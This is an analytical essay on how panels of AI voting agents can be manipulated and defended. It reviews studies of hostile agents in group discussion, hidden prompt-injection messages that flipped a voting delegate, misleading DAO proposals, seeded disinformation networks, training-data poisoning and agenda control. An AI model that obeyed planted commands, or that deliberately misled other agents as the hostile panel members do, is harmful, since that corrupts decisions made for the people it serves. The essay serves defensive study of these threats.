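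The choice of measure also affects how much an operator should trust newcomers. Nilayam and colleagues calculate a break-even point, which is how likely a newcomer must be to be hostile before adding it does more harm than good. Measured by the share of changes that are harmful, the break-even point for the Llama panel is 98%, so adding almost any newcomer looks worthwhile. Measured by final accuracy, it is only 59%, because an honest newcomer adds 29 percentage points and a hostile one takes away 20. Even that figure holds only if hostile newcomers turn up at random, whereas a manipulator would choose a panel whose decision was worth controlling.

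Stronger agents were harder to sway. When two copies of GPT-4.1 faced the same hostile model, they made harmful changes to about 14% of their answers in the first revision, compared with 13% when all three agents were honest copies. For two very small Llama models working on school arithmetic, the share rose from 32% to 42% when a hostile Gemma model joined.

These tests used problems with one correct answer, which an agent could check by redoing the calculation. The hostile agent followed a simple script, and Nilayam and colleagues found that making the script more sophisticated had no consistent effect. An agent can't check a claim that a grant will attract developers by redoing a calculation, so it may find it harder to reject a confident but dishonest argument about a proposal.

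### An attacker who knows one agent

A manipulator may control no member of the panel but know which model one of them uses. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this case with pairs of agents that discussed whether a request was harmful. The attacker tuned a text to one agent and succeeded only if both agents agreed that the harmful request was safe.

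When the attacker knew an agent built on Qwen2, a small open model, the attack's success depended heavily on that agent's partner. The attack worked 7.6% of the time when the partner was Vicuna, 20.1% with Mistral, 57.6% with Llama 2, 96.5% with Llama 3 and 98.6% with another copy of Qwen2.

The attack's success also depended on which of the two models the attacker knew. Against a pair made up of Qwen2 and Llama 3, texts tuned to Qwen2 worked 96.5% of the time, while those tuned to Llama 3 worked only 20.1%. An operator who tested only texts tuned to Llama 3 would think the pair fairly safe.

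These figures combine two effects. The text may fool the partner directly, since both agents read it, or the agent that was fooled first may persuade its partner. Voting without discussion would remove only the second effect.

Preventing a correct decision was easier than securing a particular wrong one. When any outcome other than the correct answer counted as a success, the attack's success rate rose from 57.6% to 95.1% for the pair with Llama 2, and from 20.1% to 50% for the pair with Mistral. If a pair must agree to pass a proposal, a manipulator can block it by keeping them from agreeing.

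Liu and colleagues tested groups made up of one agent the attacker knew and up to 100 copies of Llama 3, and the attack tended to succeed less often as the groups grew. In a larger group, one fooled agent has to persuade more agents to win a majority vote. They also found cases in which the attack worked better on a larger group, even though the attacker knew the same proportion of its members.

### Discussion or a silent vote?

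Nilayam and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how often discussion makes a panel lose a correct majority. In a panel of three with one hostile agent, the correct answer has a majority only if both honest agents support it. If both start out right, an immediate silent vote always gives the correct result. With discussion, the Llama panel lost 30.8% of those majorities, compared with 6.1% when gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the honest Llama copies. A silent vote is therefore safer for both panels on questions the honest agents can already answer.

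Discussion can make up for the votes it loses only by correcting the vote on questions where an honest agent starts out wrong. If it corrects 20% of those, a figure chosen only for illustration, then at a loss rate of 30.8% discussion is better only when both honest agents start out right on fewer than 39% of questions. At a loss rate of 6.1%, that threshold rises to 77%. An operator could measure the correction and loss rates by recording the agents' answers before and after a practice discussion.

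In many votes, agents are better off not discussing the proposal first. Most of the blockchain proposals that Capponi and colleagues studied had a clear winner. If agents find such proposals as easy as the human voters seem to, discussion has few mistakes to correct, but it still gives a hostile member several rounds to cause new ones.

Discussion is more promising for difficult questions where one agent can show the others evidence they can check. An agent that finds a flaw in a smart contract can point to the line of code, and an agent that notices a hidden command in a proposal can quote it. In a vote without discussion, the others may outvote an agent that saw the problem without learning what it found. The honest newcomer was probably so useful on mathematics problems because the other agents could follow its working.

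Discussion can spread mistakes even among agents built on different models. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran six different agents through five rounds of discussion on 1,317 factual questions. False claims grew by a factor of 1.34 as agents repeated what they had read. The factor was 1.45 when a few agents had many more connections than the others, which suggests a manipulator would do best by targeting a well-connected agent. The factor fell to 1.08 when the system checked claims against outside sources, gave less weight to unreliable agents and cut some of them off.

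A silent vote still exposes every agent to the proposal itself. If text planted in the proposal directly fools four of seven agents, keeping the agents apart doesn't help, and it prevents the other three from warning the four. A silent vote protects best against a manipulator who has reached only a minority of the panel. Under GenLayer's procedure, a corrupted lead validator can influence the others only once, while a hostile agent in a five-round discussion can answer their objections and try again.

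## What if the manipulator corrupts what all the agents read?

An agent can refuse every planted command and still vote wrongly because it believes a false document. A prompt injection works only if the agent mistakes text for an instruction, and developers can train models not to do that. But they can't train models to ignore evidence, because a useful agent has to change its vote when the facts change. An agent that has no other way to check an audit report can't tell a forged one from a real one.

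Different base models give little protection here. If seven agents from seven developers all read the same forged report, those that reason well from it will reach the same wrong conclusion, like the economists in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example who all relied on the same misleading balance sheets. A mixed panel helps only if enough of its agents doubt the report to decide the vote.

### Claims in the proposal itself

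In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Andrew Hall tested how far a proposer could sway an agent through the proposal text alone. He built a personal voting delegate on Claude Opus 4.5 and gave it a summary of his views on corporate governance: he likes transparency, distrusts concentrated power and dislikes proposals that put ideology before evidence. He then showed it a proposal from Microsoft shareholders for the company to report on how its AI might harm human rights. The delegate recommended voting no, for the same reasons Hall would have given.

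Hall then added the hidden message. In it, he told the delegate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street supported the proposal, that ISS and Glass Lewis recommended a yes vote, and that Microsoft wouldn't have to change any business practices. He had invented the endorsements. He also ordered the delegate to vote yes, and it switched its vote.

Hall thinks the delegate switched because it believed the endorsements. He may be right, but the message also contained a command, so the experiment can't separate the effect of false evidence from that of prompt injection. To do that, he would have needed to run it once with only the endorsements and once with only the command.

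Hall's next experiment comes closer to testing false evidence. He wrote instructions based on ISS's principles for an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 and tried it on 35 real shareholder proposals. When the instructions were worded the right way, the agent agreed with ISS more than 90% of the time. One proposal asked Disney for a quantitative report on its diversity programmes. ISS had opposed it, and so did the agent, on the grounds that it interfered with how managers run the company.

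Hall then added an "evaluation framework" section to the Disney proposal. It called the subject a priority for institutional investors and mentioned public support from major asset managers. The agent switched to supporting the proposal. Hall concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal, which has a regular format. The ISS-style agent also resisted his rewordings much better than an agent without those instructions did.

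These results cover only two proposals and two models from one developer, so they can't show how a mixed panel would react. But the trick doesn't depend on anything specific to Claude. Support from large investors is reasonable for a voter to consider, and any model might give it weight. Hall suggests instructing agents to discount claims about who backs a proposal and to look at what it would require the company to do. An agent could also look up ISS's actual recommendation, if it has access.

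Hall's warning about three systems that control 80% of proxy votes follows from this weakness. The three might be JPMorgan's Proxy IQ, a rival from BlackRock and a start-up's product, each with different prompts, training data and leanings. If they had equal shares, a text that swayed two of them would capture about 53% of all votes. Hall expects the same problem in public elections, and imagines a 2028 campaign testing the wording of a California housing measure on the major models, as campaigns now test slogans on focus groups.

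### Descriptions that hide what the code does

A blockchain proposal often has two parts: a description for the voters and code that runs if the proposal passes. Nothing forces the two to match. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a member of an organisation called Pepe Cash exploited this. The member closely copied the wording of an earlier, legitimate proposal and described a transfer of about 4 trillion tokens to a marketing wallet, but the code sent about 12.6 trillion tokens to an address the member controlled.

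Researchers have documented at least 33 attacks on DAO governance since 2016. Cai and colleagues found that a mismatch between description and code was central to 26 of them, which caused losses of about $201 million. They also checked more than 10,000 executed proposals and identified 69 more that looked clearly malicious. The organisations concerned have confirmed nine.

Agents that read only the description would probably approve such a proposal whatever base models they used, and their reasoning would be sound. They lack a second source that shows what the code will do. Cai and colleagues produce one by copying the state of the blockchain just after someone submits a proposal. On this copy, they use the addresses of past voters to simulate the whole vote, until the code runs. The simulation needs only public data and can finish while the real vote is still open.

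The record also has to be checked the right way. When Cai and colleagues asked a language model whether the description matched the recorded actions, it caught 46.6% of mismatches. When they had it take the actions one at a time and find the words in the description that justified each, their system caught 98.3%. Eight models from three developers each caught between 83% and 99%, so changing the question helped far more than changing the model would have.

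About 18% of the system's warnings were false alarms, so an operator who rejected every flagged proposal would also block some good ones. A proposer can also try to pass the check by describing a hidden transfer of control vaguely, for example by writing that "management responsibilities may be adjusted as needed". Cai and colleagues therefore count a high-risk action as described only if the description includes a specific address, amount or named operation. In their tests, this defence stopped about 80% of attempts by attackers who partly knew how the system worked.

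### False stories across many websites

Most agents also search for information, and a manipulator can publish material for them to find. The best-studied case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, concluded that the network is aimed at AI systems rather than human readers.

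NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. Each claim was presented as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. All ten chatbots repeated at least one claim, and seven cited Pravda articles as sources.

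Six of the ten chatbots repeated as fact that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Four of the ten repeated that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump. A majority vote would have accepted the first story but not the second.

The six matching answers could be due to chance, so they don't prove that the chatbots fail together. If each chatbot independently repeated a third of all false claims, six or more would repeat the false claim in a given question about 8% of the time, or on three or four of the 45 questions. The overall rate is more informative for a panel, since it shows that developers' differences did not stop any of the ten chatbots from repeating some of the network's stories.

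NewsGuard didn't say which chatbots did best in that audit, but it did for its August 2025 test, which covered false news claims more generally. Euronews (2025) reported that Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT and Meta's model in 40%, Perplexity in 47% and Inflection's Pi in 57%. The average was 35%, up from 18% a year earlier.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise in false answers to web search. In August 2024, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time, often because their training data was out of date. A year later they never declined, because they could look things up, but some of what they found was false. Retrieval likewise makes a voting agent better informed but exposes it to false information.

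### How serious is it?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed NewsGuard's findings. They criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, not publishing all its prompts, and counting some answers as failures even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok several times from Britain and Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of those 21, although it did better than most in NewsGuard's August test.

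They attribute most of the failures to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds mostly unreliable pages, whether or not anyone planned it. All 34 answers that cited the Pravda network came from questions on such subjects, rather than from questions about well-known false claims that reputable outlets had already refuted.

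A later test by NPR and NewsGuard gave a result between the two. Six chatbots with web access correctly refuted recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Bing's failed to refute the stories most of the time. The table shows these tests alongside NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

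| Test | Chatbots | Answers that repeated a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | 10 | 18% |
| NewsGuard, Pravda network, March 2025 | 10 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | more than 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | about 25%, including muddled answers |

The claims, questions and scoring differ too much to show a trend. The disagreement between NewsGuard and its critics also matters less for voting than for news. Alyukov and colleagues' findings are reassuring for ordinary users, who rarely ask about obscure subjects. But an agent voting on a grant to an unknown team, or on a proposal at a small company, will often be searching in a data void, and a manipulator can choose or invent a subject that nobody else has written about.

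### One page is sometimes enough

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, showed how little work this takes. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that he spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. He invented a championship in South Dakota and some of the competitors. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI search summaries and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

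Some of the chatbots had occasionally noted that the article might be a joke. Futurism reports that Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, and the chatbots seemed to drop their doubts, accepting the claimant's own assurance as evidence.

On a panel made up of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, the false claim would have won by two votes to one. Claude also had the lowest rate of repeating false claims in NewsGuard's August test, so the models differ in how readily they repeat claims from bad sources. But one sceptical agent can't protect a majority vote, and even that agent's answers depend on the sources it finds. NPR found more state-aligned sources in the answers where Claude failed to refute a story than in those where it succeeded.

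Nothing contradicted the hot-dog article, because nobody else had ranked journalists by this skill. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested a case where the truth was widely available. They generated four artificial webs with 15,476 articles in total about invented people, companies and events, so that models couldn't rely on memory. Agents searched these webs to answer 587 questions. In half of the runs, the researchers placed one plausible false article at the top of the first search results and left everything else in place.

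| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

None of the four models resisted the false article. Two smaller ones, o4-mini and o1-mini, failed almost entirely even without it. The agents could have searched again and compared sources, but the false article apparently didn't prompt GPT-5 to look further. It made 6.6 searches and page visits per question with the article present and 6.5 without it. The models also still expressed confidence in their wrong answers.

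A panel of these four models could not have made up for this. Their accuracy rates add up to only 47%, so three or more of them could have been right on no more than about 16% of the questions, however their errors overlapped. But Shah and Ozgur tested only OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5. A panel from several developers, or one with newer models, might do better.

People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was small and came from one of the four webs, so the figures mainly confirm that the questions were answerable. True facts appeared in several articles and false ones usually appeared in only one, so a reader who compared sources could find the right answer. The experiment tested the false article only in the top position, and Shah and Ozgur don't claim that one further down would do as much harm.

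### Shared prompts, summaries and data feeds

Agents that read different sources can still depend on one component that handles all their material. A manipulator captures the earlier panel of seven independent agents 12.6% of the time. If all seven also trust a shared summary that the manipulator can corrupt in one vote out of ten, the capture rate rises to about 21%, and adding more agents can't bring it below 10%.

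*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) found the same problem with a shared prompt in a simulated kitchen. Two robots, Alice and Bob, were putting food in a fridge. A single call to the model GPT-4o-mini chose the next action for both, based on one prompt that listed what each robot had observed. The researchers added a false notice to Alice's observations, which described a mug and an egg as contaminated and called for someone to break them. In all five runs, Bob tried to break them, although only Alice's observations contained the notice.

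When the researchers put the notice in Bob's observations instead, Alice never acted on it. Alice came first in the prompt, and Nagaraja and colleagues think the model had already chosen Alice's action before it reached the notice. With three robots, a notice given to the first affected each of the other two in three of five runs, while a notice given to the last affected neither.

Alice, the robot with the corrupted input, averaged 0.6 harmful actions per run, while Bob averaged 2.0, apparently because the model had Bob break things and kept Alice on the original task. An investigator who started with the robot that behaved most strangely would have examined the wrong input. A panel's operator could make the same mistake by checking only the agents whose votes changed.

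Giving each robot its own call to the model reduced the spread but didn't end it, and the robots still shared a memory and a task list. The samples were small and came from one inexpensive model, and the notice was partly an instruction, so this wasn't purely a test of false evidence. Still, an operator who asks one model to produce all seven agents' votes in a single prompt would create the same kind of exposure, even if the agents had different priorities.

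Sometimes the manipulator directly supplies what all the agents read. Tally, a website where DAO members vote, may show a preview of what a proposal's code will do. Cai and colleagues point out that the proposer submits this preview and that voters can't confirm it matches the code. If seven agents check the proposal's description against the preview, they are only comparing two statements from the same person.

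### Poisoned training data

A manipulator can also plant false or harmful material where developers will collect it for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes on data that included documents planted to make them produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

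An attacker therefore may not need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. Developers also gather text from the same public web, so one set of planted documents could reach several base models on a panel. But producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than favouring one side in a vote, and developers filter their data. The most immediate threat is probably that an attacker could block a decision. If approval needs five valid votes out of seven, someone who posts the trigger phrase in the discussion could stop a proposal by making three agents' answers unreadable.

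Different base models give much better protection against traits that pass between models through training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to leave only numbers, then trained another copy of the same base model on them. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The trait generally did not pass to a model with a different base.

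The same method also transferred more harmful tendencies, and a person reading the numbers would have seen nothing wrong. An operator who trains many agents on text written by one compromised model could spread a hidden bias to all those that share its base. NEAR's planned copies of a single delegate would have been exposed to this. A panel with several base models would mostly be protected, unless the models that seem different have a common ancestor.

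There is less evidence that anyone has deliberately used training data to sway public chatbots. NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suspect the Pravda network of trying. Alyukov and colleagues found little sign that it succeeded, but their test can't rule it out. The chatbots they used may search the web, so a false answer could come from either the training data or a web search.

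Models can also come to share a slant without anyone tricking them. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. The researchers think the government's control of the media had shaped the available Chinese text, and they found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. By contrast, Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that models may handle false claims much better once fact-checking articles enter their training data.

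### Answering from each source separately

The main defense against false evidence is to process each source separately, so that one bad document can influence only a small part of the decision. RobustRAG does this inside a single agent that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering with the help of retrieved documents. A RAG system normally puts all the documents into one prompt, where a single false one can affect how the model interprets the rest.

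Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, changed the procedure as follows:

1. The system fetches a set of passages, ten by default.
2. It gives each passage to the model separately, with the question, and asks for an answer based on that passage alone. If the passage contains nothing relevant, the model replies "I don't know".
3. It discards those replies and counts the remaining answers.
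4. If the question has fixed options, the most common answer wins. For open questions, the system picks out keywords, counts each keyword once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing the passages again.

Without the last step, a planted passage could repeat a word a hundred times, or carry a command into the final prompt. Because a keyword counts only once per answer, each planted passage can add at most one to that keyword's total. Xiang and colleagues also developed a version that combines the model's predictions one word at a time, which suits longer answers.

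The guarantee is easiest to follow for a question with two options, such as approving or rejecting a proposal. Suppose a manipulator plants c passages among the ten, which pushes out the c lowest-ranked genuine ones. Of the genuine passages that remain, a lead to the right answer and b to the wrong one. The planted passages can add at most c votes to the wrong answer, so the right answer is certain to win if

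a − b > c

Suppose two of the ten passages are planted. If five of the eight genuine ones lead to rejection, one to approval and two to "I don't know", then a − b is 4, which is more than 2, so the system is certain to reject. Now suppose four are planted. If four of the six genuine ones lead to rejection, one to approval and one to "I don't know", then a − b is 3, which is less than 4, and the manipulator can win by five votes to four.

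The promise holds whatever the manipulator writes in the planted passages and wherever those passages rank in the results, even if the manipulator knows the model, the question and the whole defence. This is much stronger than showing that a system survived particular attacks, since a better attack may appear later. A planted passage gets no extra weight for ranking first, which removes the advantage that Shah and Ozgur's false article had.

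With one planted passage out of ten, Xiang and colleagues' system, RobustRAG, guaranteed correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions when it used a small model, Mistral-7B. It answered 81% correctly when nobody attacked it. For short open questions, the guaranteed share was 26% to 38%, depending on the model and test. In actual attacks, the manipulator got the chosen answer at most 15% of the time, though the attacks had often succeeded more than 80% of the time against ordinary retrieval. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

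An operator could apply the same idea to a panel by giving each agent different sources, so that one planted page would reach one agent out of seven instead of all of them. But each agent would then know less. Xiang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they put several passages into each group. The answers generally improved, but there were fewer groups to outvote a corrupted one.

### What the guarantee leaves out

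RobustRAG works best when a single passage is enough to answer the question. But judging a proposal usually requires several facts, such as the budget in one document and the team's record in another. Shah and Ozgur designed their questions so that no single article contained the whole answer, and a model that read each article separately might have answered "I don't know" every time. Xiang and colleagues suggested breaking such questions into smaller ones but had not tested this.

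The method also fails in a data void, where the planted page is the only one that discusses a subject. The nine other passages then produce no answer, and the false claim wins by one vote to none. The keyword version has the same weakness because it lowers its threshold when few passages give an answer. Germain's hot-dog article would probably have got past the method.

The agents also all have to read the same proposal text, since each has to know what it is voting on. Separate sources help against a misleading proposal only if the agents use them to check the proposer's claims, as with Cai and colleagues' simulation of the code.

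The most serious gap is that the guarantee counts passages regardless of where they came from. The four planted passages in the example above could be one article on four websites. Xiang and colleagues argue that a manipulator is unlikely to control many of the top search results, and they state that useful genuine passages must outnumber malicious ones. When they let the manipulator corrupt five of the ten passages, the guaranteed accuracy fell to zero.

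The Pravda network exists to produce such copies. It publishes the same stories in dozens of languages on sites that look independent, some named after Ukrainian cities and others after Trump, NATO or the French president. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot cited three articles to support the Truth Social story, all from a single Pravda site. RobustRAG would have counted them as three separate pieces of evidence, and so would a panel whose agents each read one of them.

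An operator could count all passages with the same origin as one. That would stop the simplest version of the attack, in which many pages share a domain. Tracing copies across domains is harder. NewsGuard notes that the network keeps adding new sites, and that blocking them all would still leave the state media and influencers it takes its stories from.

Copies also spread to places that readers trust more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes, which users write to correct misleading posts, have cited Pravda pages as sources. Three agents could therefore consult an encyclopaedia, a fact-checking note and a news site and all rely on the same false story.

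## Do different priorities protect a vote, or give the manipulator more to work with?

Agents on a panel can differ in their priorities, their base models, both or neither. An operator can run three agents on one base model and tell one to prioritize the budget, another safety and the third growth, with a proposal passing if two of them approve. This takes only three sets of instructions, so it is much easier than finding three good models from different developers. NEAR planned a version of this, in which users would copy one delegate and change its criteria.

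### When a false claim moves only one agent

Suppose three agents would all reject a bad proposal, so the manipulator adds a false claim that it will save money. A typical agent believes this claim 30% of the time. If all three agents weighed cost and ran on the same model, they would probably all believe the claim or all doubt it, so this one lie would win the vote about 30% of the time. If the agents have separate priorities, the lie wins over only the budget agent, and the proposal still loses 2 to 1. To win, the manipulator also needs a false claim about safety or growth.

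If the agents believe or doubt these claims independently, lies targeting two agents' priorities win the vote 9% of the time. Lies targeting all three win it 21.6% of the time, because fooling any two agents is enough. That isn't far below the 30% success rate of a single lie against a panel with identical priorities, so most of the protection has to come from the risk of telling more lies. Suppose a fact-checker catches each false claim half the time, and one exposed lie sinks the proposal. The single lie then wins over the panel with identical priorities 15% of the time, while the best attack on the panel with separate priorities succeeds 2.7% of the time.

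This arithmetic applies only to claims that bear on one priority. The endorsements Hall invented for his Microsoft proposal could sway an agent that prioritizes safety as easily as one that prioritizes the budget. A hidden command doesn't have to address any priority, and three copies of one model will tend to all obey it or all refuse it. But Hall found that an agent with detailed principles was harder to persuade, so careful instructions may help a little even when every agent gets the same ones.

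The protection also shrinks when a proposal really would benefit one agent's priority. If it would help growth, the growth agent approves it without being lied to, and the manipulator needs only one of the other two. Lying to both then succeeds 51% of the time, compared with 30% against three identical agents that weigh everything and would otherwise reject the proposal. Even with the fact-checker, telling one lie succeeds 15% of the time against either panel. Agents with different priorities will often split like this on real proposals.

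### Winning the vote with true information

A manipulator may not need to lie. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) models a politician who wants a proposal to pass and can choose which test or pilot study the voters will see. The voters know how the test works, see its true result and update their beliefs correctly.

The paper's opening example has three voters and three equally likely situations. Keeping things as they are gives everyone a payoff of zero, while the proposal helps one voter and hurts the other two.

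| Voter | Situation a | Situation b | Situation c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

With no information, each voter expects to lose 0.3 on average and votes no. With full information, the two losers outvote the winner. So the politician designs a test that only rules out one of the two false situations, picked at random. If the test rules out c, A and B each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, for an average gain of 0.05, so both approve. Likewise, A and C approve if it rules out b, and B and C approve if it rules out a.

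Some pair of voters always approves, so the proposal passes every time and each voter loses 0.3 on average. This happens even though every test result is true and every voter draws the right conclusion from it.

If all three voters instead have A's payoffs, the politician can't exploit differences between them. The politician's best test always gives a good result in situation a and does so 55% of the time in the other two situations. A good result is then just convincing enough for the voters to approve the proposal, so it passes 70% of the time, and the voters break even on average. Giving the voters different priorities raises the politician's success rate from 70% to 100% and leaves all of them worse off.

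Something similar could happen on a panel of three agents that each guard a different programme. If a reform will benefit one programme at the expense of the other two, and the agents don't know which, its proposer could publish an honest study showing that one of the programmes will not gain. The other two agents would then each see a fair chance that its own programme will gain, and vote yes.

A manipulator can harm voters even when their interests aren't opposed. In another of Alonso and Câmara's examples, all three voters would make the same choice if they knew the facts, but they differ in how much they gain or lose. A manipulator who targets different pairs of them still leaves a majority worse off. A manipulator may therefore be able to exploit two agents that both care about cost and safety but weigh them differently.

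Whether the politician's test can hurt voters depends on the decision rule. Under unanimity, the test never makes any voter worse off on average than having no test. In the three-voter example, it can't get the proposal passed, because total losses exceed total gains in every situation, so no information can make all three voters expect a gain. Under simple majority, at least half of the voters never benefit from the test, and it makes them worse off whenever the politician has to target different coalitions.

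The model idealizes both the voters and the proposer. Real agents don't update their beliefs perfectly, and a real proposer can run five pilots and publish only the best one. An agent that didn't suspect this selective publishing would be easier to mislead than the model's voters. Distrusting every study the proposer paid for would make an agent harder to mislead, but the agent would also reject some good evidence.

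Identical priorities don't fully protect a vote either. *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2023) studies a sender who gives voters with the same preferences separate, private messages. In the example with three copies of A, a politician with private channels could send good news to only two of the three when the proposal is bad. Each voter would then see false good news less often and so trust good news more. If each votes on its own message alone, the proposal passes about 88% of the time, up from 70%. Giving agents separate sources helps protect against one false page, but it could give a manipulator who controls several of those sources the same kind of private channels.

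### Winning with a series of proposals

Whoever writes the proposals also chooses what comes to a vote and in what order, which political scientists call agenda control. McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that when voters care about more than one thing, some chain of majority votes almost always leads from any starting point to any outcome the agenda setter wants.

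Suppose three agents, A, B and C, vote on how to divide a budget of 99 units. Each protects one programme's share, and whoever writes the proposals keeps whatever the programmes don't get. Each agent compares only the two options being voted on and chooses the one that gives its programme more.

| Vote | Current split | Proposed split | In favour | Against | Left for the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
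| 1 | 33/33/33 | 50/49/0 | A and B | C | 0 |
| 2 | 50/49/0 | 0/50/1 | B and C | A | 48 |
| 3 | 0/50/1 | 1/0/2 | A and C | B | 96 |

After three votes, the programmes have three units between them and the proposer has 96. All three agents would have rejected 1/0/2 in a direct vote against 33/33/33. Yet nobody deceived them, and each followed its instructions correctly every time. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences and noted that an agenda can lead to outcomes that are worse for everyone.

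Different base models would not have helped, because the agents made no error that a better or more independent model could have avoided. Identical priorities would have helped, because three agents that all wanted to maximise total spending on the programmes would have voted 3 to 0 against the second proposal, which cut that total from 99 to 51.

How priorities differ also matters. If agents differ only along one scale, such as how much risk they accept, the option preferred by the agent in the middle would beat any other in a majority vote. A series of majority votes in which agents vote honestly then can't end at an option that most of them like less than the starting point. That can happen when agents guard separate things, as the budget, safety and growth agents do.

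### What the trick depends on

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists the conditions an agenda setter needs to be all-powerful. One is knowing every voter's preferences, which is hard with people. It could be easy with AI agents, since an operator may publish their instructions so that outsiders can audit them. Even if the instructions are secret, a manipulator may be able to infer them from past votes.

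Voters must also be willing to switch for small gains, though in the budget example the gains need not be tiny. If each agent demanded at least five extra units before approving a change, the proposer could still move from 33/33/33 to 38/38/0, then to 43/0/5 and then to 0/5/10, and keep 84 units. To stop the first step, the agents would have to demand at least 17 extra units, and they would then also reject many good proposals.

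The setter must be free to make as many proposals as the plan requires. Feld and colleagues show that this requirement can be a serious obstacle when voters' positions are spread fairly evenly around a centre, because moving the outcome far from that centre takes many votes, with proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other. Someone watching the whole series would probably notice the swings, even if each agent looked at only one vote.

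The manipulator must also be the only one making proposals. Otherwise, once the budget stands at 1/0/2, any other member could propose 33/33/33 and win 3 to 0. That proposal would come too late if the last vote had already sent the money to the manipulator.

Several rules block or limit the trick:

- **A final vote against the original option.** The proposer can then reach only outcomes that beat 33/33/33 directly. The best of these for the proposer is 34/34/0, which yields 31 units instead of 96. C's programme still loses everything.
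- **Unanimity.** Any agent can veto a loss to its programme, so the proposer gets nothing, though blocking good proposals becomes easier.
- **One issue at a time.** Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, responded to McKelvey by studying votes on a single dimension. If a vote concerns only A's share, the proposer can't use it to offer B and C anything. But B and C must then vote no when they have nothing to gain.

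### Agents that look ahead

The agents in the budget example are short-sighted. Having each one consider where a vote is leading helps if the proposer has to announce the full list of proposals in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that this fails if the proposer can choose each new proposal after seeing the last result.

Working backwards through three rounds of voting on the same budget shows why. If 33/33/33 is still in place before the last round, the proposer wins by offering two agents one extra unit each, for example 34/34/0. If 34/34/0 is in place instead, the smallest winning offer is 35/0/1. If 35/0/1 is in place, the smallest winning offer is 0/1/2.

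In the first round, the proposer offers 34/34/0. If the agents reject it, two rounds remain and the budget ends at 35/0/1. If they accept it, the budget ends at 0/1/2. B and C each end up with one more unit by accepting, so they vote yes. The proposer still takes 96 units, even though they know exactly what the final split will be.

Requiring a larger majority only slows this down, and only a rule that gives some agent a veto stops it. When a proposal divides something transferable between agents, the proposer needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, where n is the number of agents and q is the number of votes required. With seven agents, that means three rounds for a simple majority, four if five must agree and seven if six must agree.

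Ali and colleagues also find that attaching payments to any decision gives the proposer this power. A manipulator who wants a technical change could therefore bundle it with grants that appeal to different agents in turn. But the theorem assumes a single proposer, preferences that everyone knows and a fixed last round. Earlier work they cite found that a proposer has much less power if the group can keep reconsidering without a deadline.

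### Do assigned priorities change votes at all?

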